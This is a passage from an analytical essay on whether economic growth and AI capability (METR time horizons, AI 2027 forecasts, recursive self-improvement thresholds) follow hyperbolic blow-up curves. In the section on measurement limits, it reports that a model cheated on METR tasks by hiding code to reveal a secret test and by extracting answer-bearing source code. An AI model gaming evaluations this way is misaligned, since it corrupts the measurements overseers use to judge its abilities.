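Christiano raised a different objection in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have risen 13,000-fold by AD 1. Nobody believes it rose by anything like that much, so growth must have accelerated. But he also calculated that if the figure for AD 1 is badly off and output only doubled by 1500, the same method gives a hundredfold rise before AD 1, which is not far from the 40-fold to 75-fold rise in the table's population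 figures. So the argument for acceleration within the farming era depends on an estimate for AD 1 that could be wrong by a factor of two. Garfinkel added that one fast millennium might be due to chance.

Archaeological data can partly replace these guesses. The number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive, and Garfinkel collected studies in which such counts surge in different regions at different times, apparently when intensive farming began there. That looks like a series of local phase changes. Christiano suspected that researchers had dated the start of intensive farming to match the surge. Garfinkel could not rule this out, and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data cannot distinguish one accelerating curve from a series of phases at all.

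They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed ways in which farming societies differed from industrial ones: nearly all their energy came from plants and muscle, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, most people were uneducated and unfree, and organized research hardly existed. Christiano replied that a long list makes a jump less likely, because many separate causes would change at different times and add up to a gradual change. A jump needs one change that sets off the others, and Garfinkel's example was Robert Allen's account of England. In that account, a trade boom raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines then kept growth going. In the language of phase transitions, this is a threshold with a feedback that sustains the change. The account is plausible, but it covers only one country and can't be tested by rerunning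 history.

The industrial era has much better data, which fit a series of phases better than one accelerating curve. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. World growth did accelerate until the 1960s, but largely because more countries were industrializing, just as Hanson's total grows faster while industry's share rises. The phase account doesn't explain why American growth per person stayed steady while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7% a year over the same two centuries. Roodman finds no theory that explains constant growth per person as simply as Kremer's feedback explains acceleration.

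Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating curve to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. Garfinkel thought the two accounts were at least comparably plausible. Growth certainly accelerated over the 12,000 years as a whole. It may also have accelerated within the farming era, but there is very little evidence to support a forecast that depends on this, as an extrapolated blow-up date does.

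### New fits in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has refined the fitted curves more than the underlying data. The March 2025 version of *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits world output since AD 700 with a hyperbola proportional to 1/(T − t)². That corresponds to an e of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all long series of this kind rely on much the same historical guesswork.

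The same paper examines two lists of milestones, such as the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. Some researchers call these events "biological phase transitions", and the gaps between them shrink along a hyperbola, so here the series of phases is also a blow-up. The number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t) for one list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for the other, where t is the year. At the start of 2026, the second formula gives nearly two milestones a year, but 2025 had no obvious event comparable to the Cambrian explosion. People who compile such lists also remember recent events more easily than remote ones, which would make the gaps shrink even if nothing had accelerated.

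The paper's patent data are evidence against a continuing acceleration. The number of United States patents grew very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. Patents are a crude count of ideas, and a change in the law can raise or lower their number, but they are relevant because Kremer's feedback works through ideas.

Roodman released his technical paper as a preprint in May 2026. The median blow-up year is still 2047, from data that end in 2019.

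### What would make growth explode

If the feedback was real, something weakened it. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson blames falling birth rates, as Alexander did, and adds that new ideas get harder to find, so it takes a growing number of researchers to keep growth steady. This would explain why growth has not risen since 1880. Machine researchers could restore the feedback. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) later assessed the chance of explosive growth, defined as world output growing by more than 30% a year, at some point before 2100.

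Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out what machines would have to do. In the milder case, their Type I explosion, they take over all production while technology improves at its own steady pace. Output is then A·K, where K is capital, and society invests a share s of it:

dK/dt = s·A·K

The growth rate of capital is s·A, which rises exponentially as technology improves. If the rate starts at 3% a year and technology improves by 2% a year, capital's growth rate reaches 22% a year after a century and 164% after two. The rate has no upper limit, but capital and output are finite at every date.

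A single task that only people can do is enough to stop this if nothing can substitute for it. Let output be 2/(1/K + 1/L), where K is machines and L is human work. With L fixed at 1, raising K from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to about 1.8. Raising K to 1,000 brings output to about 1.998, and no number of machines will bring it to 2. Growth then depends on the part of the economy that is hardest to improve.

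Infinite output in finite time, the Type II explosion, requires machines to speed up research too. In a simplified version of the model with a fixed number of people,

output = A·K^α

dA/dt = K^β·A^φ

Here α is the weight of capital in production, β is its weight in research, and φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. A negative φ means that each discovery makes the next one harder. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

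β/(1 − α) + φ > 1

Neither production nor research has to be fully automated for this. If α is 1/3, about capital's actual share of income, and φ is zero, β only has to exceed 2/3. But Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on American data, that implies a φ of about −2.1. Even if machines did all the research (β = 1), α would then have to exceed 0.68, about twice capital's current share of income. The bottleneck can be a research task that needs people, ideas that get harder to find too quickly, or too small a role for machines in ordinary production, which limits how fast output can pay for more machines.

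### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for such changes in the economy itself in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021. His main question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper. If firms respond by using 5% more of it, its share of their spending falls, and the inputs that are still scarce hold growth back. If they use 20% more, its share rises, and growth speeds up because the economy depends more and more on its fastest-improving part.

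An economy on the second path should show faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a larger role for information technology within capital. Only two of Nordhaus's tests pointed towards acceleration. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that the singularity would be many decades away. Productivity growth had not picked up, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

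These tests work better for the single curve than for a new mode. On a curve like Roodman's, growth rises for decades before the blow-up, so the lack of such a rise now counts heavily against a date as early as 2047. A new mode would at first be too small to show up in national accounts. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. It adds a tenth of a percentage point to growth, less than the usual revisions to the figures. Seven years later, it would make up about a tenth of the economy and add around ten percentage points.

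## Forecasts of AI progress that contain a blow-up, 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus's tests could miss a fast-growing AI sector for years, so forecasters have also looked for acceleration in what AI systems can do. Many of them use the time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to its success rate at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may need only minutes.

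In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described a model for the scenario's dates. It estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer and is efficient enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of the company's computing power. The simpler of the paper's two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for that job.

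### Forty-five months to infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast starts in March 2025, when the best 80% time horizon (the same measure with a stricter success rate) was 15 minutes and, they estimated, doubling every 4.5 months. Their model has three branches. In the first, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. In the second, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in the third, 10% more. Lifland gave these branches probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.

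They took the accelerating branch seriously for two reasons. METR's data showed faster doubling since 2024 than over the whole period from 2019. Also, for people, the step from a one-month task to a two-month task seems smaller than the step from one day to two, because anyone who can plan and correct mistakes for a month can probably keep going.

Like Sornette and Cauwels's shrinking doublings, the accelerating branch has a finite sum:

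4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028. The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

H = 15 minutes × (45 / (45 − t))^6.58

This is the growth law with an e of about 0.15, a weak feedback.

| Months after March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
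|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 work-years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million work-years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

A work-year here is 2,000 hours. At a constant pace, 45 months is enough for ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by 1,024.

A superhuman coder needs only a finite horizon on METR's kind of task. Lifland's middle estimate was ten work-years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Reaching ten work-years from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings. Without the model's other adjustments, those doublings take 37 months in the accelerating branch, 73 at a constant pace and 168 in the slowing branch. The date therefore ranges from 2028 to 2039, depending on the branch.

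The starting point matters much less. The table below shows how long the horizon would take to reach ten work-years if AI had been far weaker in March 2025.

| Horizon in March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 145 months | 43 months |

In the accelerating branch, a system that could only do tasks as short as a blink would still be only about half a year behind the real one. Lifland answered that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of that branch, since the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons. That is reasonable, but it means the date of the infinity comes from a judgement about when the acceleration begins, which METR's measurements can't provide.

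### The critique and the repairs

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The accelerating branch now applied from the start in only 25% of simulations, and became more likely as the horizon grew. This change delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by five months. A more careful treatment of diminishing returns in research delayed it by another 13 months. Together with smaller changes, these moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

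The second correction mattered more because the model has another source of acceleration. As AI systems improve, they speed up AI research, which shortens the doubling time in every branch, including the one labelled "exponential".

In June the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized both methods at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The main objection was that neither the arguments nor the data justified the accelerating curve. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded "important limitations and a few outright errors", but maintained that a flawed model combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. Fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had found moved Lifland's median for the simpler method to November 2029, 27 months later than the original.

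The forecasters later documented an error that shows how easily such a model can produce exaggerated results. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The forecasters wanted the speed-up halfway there to be 1.87, which is 1 plus the geometric mean of the extra speed at each end, 0.1 and 7.5. Their code instead used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. They estimated that the error moved the median by about nine months.

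In December 2025 AI Futures Project published a successor, the *AI Futures Model*, which put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model had. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research. The new model still allows each doubling to be easier than the last, but it measures the difficulty in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months. A shrinking series then adds up to a finite amount of effective compute, so the date of the infinity depends on how quickly companies can supply that amount. Slower investment in chips would delay the infinity, whereas in the April series on its own it comes after 45 months regardless of investment.

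### What an infinite horizon would mean

The AI Futures Project has argued that if an AI system will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the trend has to reach infinity on some date, because that system will have no finite horizon. A physicist who commented on the organisation's blog called such curves "unphysical" and said an exponential is usually the right choice.

The defence is correct that an infinite horizon does not require infinite ability. In fact it may require very little. Suppose that a system's success rate on a task of L hours is

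f + (1 − f) / (1 + L)

where f is the rate that success falls towards as tasks become endlessly long. The success rate is 50% when L equals 0.5/(0.5 − f), and 80% when L equals 0.2/(0.8 − f).

| f, success on endlessly long tasks | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 49% | 50 hours | 39 minutes |
| 49.9% | 500 hours | 40 minutes |
| 50% | infinite | 40 minutes |
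| 60% | infinite | 1 hour |

If f rises by one percentage point a month, the 50% horizon follows an exact hyperbola and becomes infinite on the date f reaches 50%. On that date the system still fails at half of all very long tasks, and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes. A plot of f over time is a straight line, with no change on that date.

METR's own curve falls to zero for very long tasks, with no such floor, so METR's horizon stays finite as long as success declines with length.

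The example works because the horizon is a reciprocal, and the reciprocal of a hyperbola 1/(T − t) is a straight line that passes smoothly through zero. Opticians measure lenses by both focal length and its reciprocal, power. As a magnifying lens gets flatter, its focal length rises from one metre to two, then to ten, and becomes infinite when the glass is flat. If the glass then curves the other way, the focal length returns from minus infinity. Over the same changes, the power falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 to 0 and then becomes negative. Flat glass is an ordinary object, and its infinite focal length is a result of the choice of measure.

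Whether a blow-up in the time horizon matters therefore depends on which quantities track the horizon and which track its reciprocal. The value of AI's work would also blow up if it were proportional to the horizon, but it would rise only slightly if it were proportional to the share of tasks that AI completes.

The defence also doesn't support the shape of the curve. The horizon could grow exponentially for years and then jump to infinity once AI acquires some general skill, without the doubling time gradually shortening first. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and if each takes 15% less, after 30. If the doublings start getting shorter only when the horizon reaches a work-month, the date at which it becomes infinite moves from December 2028 to the middle of 2032.

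Exponential growth might have the same practical effect as a blow-up. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months, it passes a billion work-years in 2041. No organisation has a project that long, so by then it would make no difference whether the horizon was finite. Nobody could measure the difference either, because METR needs to know how long people take to do the same tasks.

### A hyperbola, a break or neither

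In its January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and calculated the frontier horizon's doubling time, using data from three starting years. The table's last column gives what the average doubling time would have been over the same periods, up to November 2025, if the accelerating branch of the AI 2027 model had held.

| Data since | METR's old tasks | METR's new tasks | AI 2027 accelerating branch |
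|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | about 220 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 165 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 150 days |

The doubling time falls in every column, as it should if growth is superexponential. But it falls gradually in the accelerating branch, whereas METR's figures drop sharply for data that start in 2024. That looks more like a switch from one exponential to a faster one. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart this way, with a doubling time of about seven months up to 2024 and about 3.5 months afterwards.

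Results for individual models complicate both readings. On METR's new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had one of 3.6 minutes. Part of the fast growth since 2024 is therefore a recovery from a year with almost none. In 2025, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 121 for o3 in April, 214 for GPT-5 in August and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Those steps correspond to doubling times of about 50, 137 and 188 days, which lengthened over the year instead of shortening as a hyperbola requires.

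These steps are too uncertain to distinguish a constant doubling time from an accelerating trend. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 240 minutes after nine months, and the accelerating branch gives 260. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. The January update, which changed the tasks and the software that runs the tests, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut the November GPT-4's by 57%. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

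Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The same kind of analysis gives a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

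A one-time change in method would produce a break followed by steady growth, while feedback would make growth keep speeding up. Epoch's index fits the break better. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, and Epoch's figures up to September 2026 give 14 points a year. If each point on the index corresponds to the same percentage change in the time horizon, the yearly gain would have doubled between April 2024 and September 2026 under the accelerating branch.

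This test also depends on the choice of scale, since steady growth in the index matches exponential growth in the horizon only if that correspondence holds. One advantage of the index over METR's series is that it combines many benchmarks, so no single set of tasks has to cover the whole range from GPT-4 to the models of 2026.

### Two published hyperbolas

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a blogger fitted hyperbolas directly to METR's horizons. With a horizon proportional to 1/(T − t)³, the curve reached infinity on 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. The hyperbola appeared to fit better than an exponential in a faulty comparison, in which the blogger had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting the horizons gives the most weight to the largest values, while fitting their logarithms gives equal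 weight to equal percentage errors, so the errors aren't comparable. When a reader fitted both curves the same way, the exponential did better on both the raw and logarithmic scales, and the blogger accepted the correction.

The half-joking post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) fits a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on the exam-like benchmark MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. It sensibly counts a series as blowing up only if the fit is best with the infinity at a particular date and gets worse with earlier or later dates. For a series that is really a straight line, the fit keeps improving as the date moves later, because a hyperbola whose infinity is very far away is almost straight. Only the number of papers met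 this test, with an infinity on a Tuesday in 2034.

From this, the post concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. The excitement may be accelerating, but the constant rate of improvement depends on the choice of measures. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they could not blow up whatever happened to AI. The post takes the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, and a straight line on that scale is exponential growth. The code series has only two points, so a straight line and a curve that blows up can both fit it.

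A straight-line decline in the time between releases is enough to produce an infinity. If the interval shrinks from twelve months to eight to four and continues along that line, it reaches zero on a definite date. The number of releases per year is the reciprocal of the interval in years, so it rises from 1 to 1.5 to 3 and becomes infinite on that date. The same release dates give a straight line or a blow-up, depending on whether someone plots months per release or releases per year.

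In the post, as in Johansen and Sornette's work, the infinity is a sign that the present pattern must break or level off by the date of the blow-up. The post calls that date "a phase transition marker, not a physical prediction".

### When the ruler runs out

METR's series of time-horizon estimates has become harder to interpret at the point where a hyperbola and an exponential diverge. In spring 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. That is above both branches of the AI 2027 model, which give about 7 and 9 hours when started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon. But METR warns on the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses.

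A test that runs out of hard tasks can produce a blow-up in the estimated time horizon. If a system completes every task, no finite horizon fits its results best, because a longer one always fits at least as well. As the number of failures approaches zero, the estimate rises steeply and its upper limit rises even faster. A chart of these estimates can therefore curve upwards towards infinity while the systems improve at a steady pace.

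METR has encountered milder versions of this. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but barely changed those of older ones. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether runs in which the model cheated were counted as failures or successes. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

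A new set of tasks followed on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Progress is weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

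The weak results matter because the defence of an infinite horizon depends on success at every kind of long task. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because computers can check the results automatically. But a long project also contains choices that nobody can check for months, such as which research direction to pursue. The horizon could stay short for this kind of work even if it grows quickly for coding and mathematics.

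### Horizons in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimates that the share of the company's research tasks that AI agents complete on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

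These figures can be roughly converted into time horizons by taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates for each month.

| Month in 2026 | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles in about five months, close to METR's trend, but it is far shorter than METR's 16 hours. The 80% horizon hardly changes. Success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and raises the length where it crosses 50% much more than the length where it crosses 80%. The second column extends the curve well beyond the data, so its values could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

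The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at the stricter threshold of 80% success, the horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or extensions of METR's chart predict, and that the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that contain only tasks with clear-cut results. He makes a good case against reading METR's horizons as the length of job one can hand to an AI. But four months of one company's estimates are weaker evidence about the long-run trend, and the 50% horizon may matter more to a user who can easily check results.

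### A second acceleration

Epoch's index shows steady growth among released models. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked with internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, with most of the evidence it found most informative redacted at Anthropic's request. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

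Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. If he is right, the record has at least two accelerations, one in 2024 and one since late 2025, rather than a single break.

The new figure fits a hyperbola better than Epoch's does. On the accelerating branch of the AI 2027 model, growth in the year to October 2026 would be about 1.5 times as fast as in METR's earlier period, which is at the lower edge of the range. But the figure fits equally well with a second break after which growth stays at the new rate. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

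The two interpretations lead to very different forecasts. If the pace has doubled and stays there, each calendar year brings two years of AI progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled over the past year and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, the pace becomes infinite in the autumn of 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds in this general way, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

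The AI Futures Project also updated its forecasts in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the shift towards earlier dates but thinks some people go too far in treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He notes that a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot. One year of faster progress gives an estimate of the pace but almost no information about whether the pace will keep rising, so the forecast depends on how much improvements in AI speed up the research that produces the next systems.

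## The threshold for self-sustaining AI research, and the claims of 2026

Alan Turing (1950) asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", meaning that one idea given to it could set off many more. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. When a neutron enters a pile smaller than the critical size, the disturbance dies away. In a larger pile, it can grow until the pile is destroyed. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that a few were supercritical and could develop one idea into a whole theory.

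Suppose each idea leads to k further ideas on average. One idea then starts a chain of 1 + k + k² + ... ideas, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. That is 2 ideas at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The total goes to infinity as k approaches 1, but this is a blow-up in k, not in time. If k stays at 0.99, the chain ends after about 100 ideas, while at a constant 1.1 each generation is 10% larger than the last, which is ordinary exponential growth.

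A chain above the threshold can still die out by chance. If the number of replies to each idea follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the probability that the chain never ends is zero when k is 1 or less. It is 2% at k = 1.01, 18% at 1.1 and 80% at 2. The graph of this probability has a corner at k = 1 but no jump, as in a continuous phase transition.

A pile can also cross the threshold without any visible sign. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first one in Chicago in December 1942, they needed instruments to tell whether it had crossed. Each generation of neutrons was only about 0.06% larger than the last, and some neutrons emerge seconds late, which slowed the chain reaction further. Its intensity took about two minutes to double.

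Turing admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument, and he had no way to count how many new ideas an idea produces. Economists now ask the same question about research effort, which is somewhat easier to measure.

### When doubling times shrink

In the simplest version, AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software counts as twice as good when the same chips can do twice as much research. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

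To double software once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, and above 1 when r is below 1.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time, compared with the last | Infinity after, if the first doubling takes a year |
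|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | twice as long | never |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer | never |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | never |
| 1.05 | 1.94 times | 3% less | 31 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% less | 9 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 29% less | 3.4 years |

In the growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), e equals 1 − 1/r. Every doubling in Yudkowsky's 1996 series takes the same amount of work, which corresponds to an infinite r.

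Software also improves without limit when r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, software is about 6 times as good after three years with r = 0.8, and about 11 times as good with r = 1.2. With r = 0.8, it is about 70 times as good after ten years. With r = 1.2, the improvement becomes infinite shortly after nine years.

### How far this resembles a phase change

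Here r is the control variable, and a suitable order parameter is the reciprocal of the time until the blow-up, which is zero for every r up to 1 and rises from zero above it. The growth law changes character at this critical value, as a magnet does at its threshold temperature, but nothing has to jump when r passes 1. If r is 1.01 and the first doubling takes a year, the blow-up is still 146 years away.

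The transition is perfectly sharp only if software can keep doubling forever, just as a magnet's is sharp only with infinitely many atoms. If software can double only ten more times, those doublings take 10.3 years with r = 0.99 and 9.7 years with r = 1.01. Which side of the threshold r is on would then matter little to someone living through those years.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out a threshold much closer to Turing's. His reproduction number is

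R = χ·a / σ

Here a is how much a small step in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder the same step makes further research. If a step could raise productivity by 30%, half the gain survives, and research gets 10% harder, R is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.1, or 1.5. When R is above 1, as it is here, small improvements lead to larger ones. When R is below 1, their effects fade.

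In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing R, because they scale the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that R is above 1, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like one that is merely speeding up. Delay also limits how fast gains grow, as it did in the pile. If an improvement takes six months to reach the next system and R is 1.2, the effect of a small gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much a company spends on research.

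Burtsev runs scenarios with different values of a. In the table, the highest R comes from his formula, and the last column is his simulated time between the ability levels he labels human-level AI and superintelligence.

| Potential gain a | Highest R | Years from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 0.45 |

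Even feedback far below the threshold shortens the timeline by 19 years. In the third row, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before human-level AI, but the lead gained during this brief amplification lasts. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the years are not forecasts. His model has no counterpart to supercooling or latent heat, and the supercritical state ends once research gets hard enough. A new scientific idea could then open more room for improvement and start another supercritical period.

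Companies can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Two lumps of uranium, each too small for a self-sustaining chain reaction, can become supercritical when pushed together. Suppose three laboratories each have an internal R of 0.6, and each gains 0.25 from each of the other two through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The combined R is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. None of the three would find a self-sustaining loop by studying only its own work.

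### Estimates of the loop in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish "self-sustaining acceleration" from an "intelligence explosion". Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays constant. They use "intelligence explosion" only for a blow-up, though Good's original argument did not contain one. Self-sustaining acceleration can continue forever without a blow-up, as in Sandberg's double exponential.

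Whether acceleration sustains itself depends, in their model, on the product of three numbers. If it exceeds 1, the loop is strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first number, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, so companies needed about a third as much computing power for the same result. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. Other estimates of r, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, have margins of error wide enough to include values above and below 1.

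The r table assumed that software twice as good supplies twice the research effort. The other two numbers replace that assumption with data. The first is how much capability rises with efficiency. Epoch's index gains about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of efficiency produces the same gain. The second is how much each point adds to research effort. If r is 1, each point has to add about 15% for AI research to sustain itself.

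They have only a rough guess for this last number. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

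The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which makes r 2.1 if research effort still only triples. They consider the engineers' fourfold figure very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the product of the three numbers for each combination.

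| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra effort needed per point | Product if AI doubles productivity | Product if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Of the four combinations, only the one with the highest estimate for both inputs passes the threshold. But all four spread the productivity gain evenly over 16 points. If AI contributed nothing over the first eight points and produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, each of those last eight raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold even with the lower efficiency figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

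Better AI also earns revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a slower feedback loop. In the extended model, the strengths of the loops add up, so if the research loop has a strength of 0.56, economic loops with a combined strength of 0.44 would bring the total to the threshold of 1.

### What could weaken it

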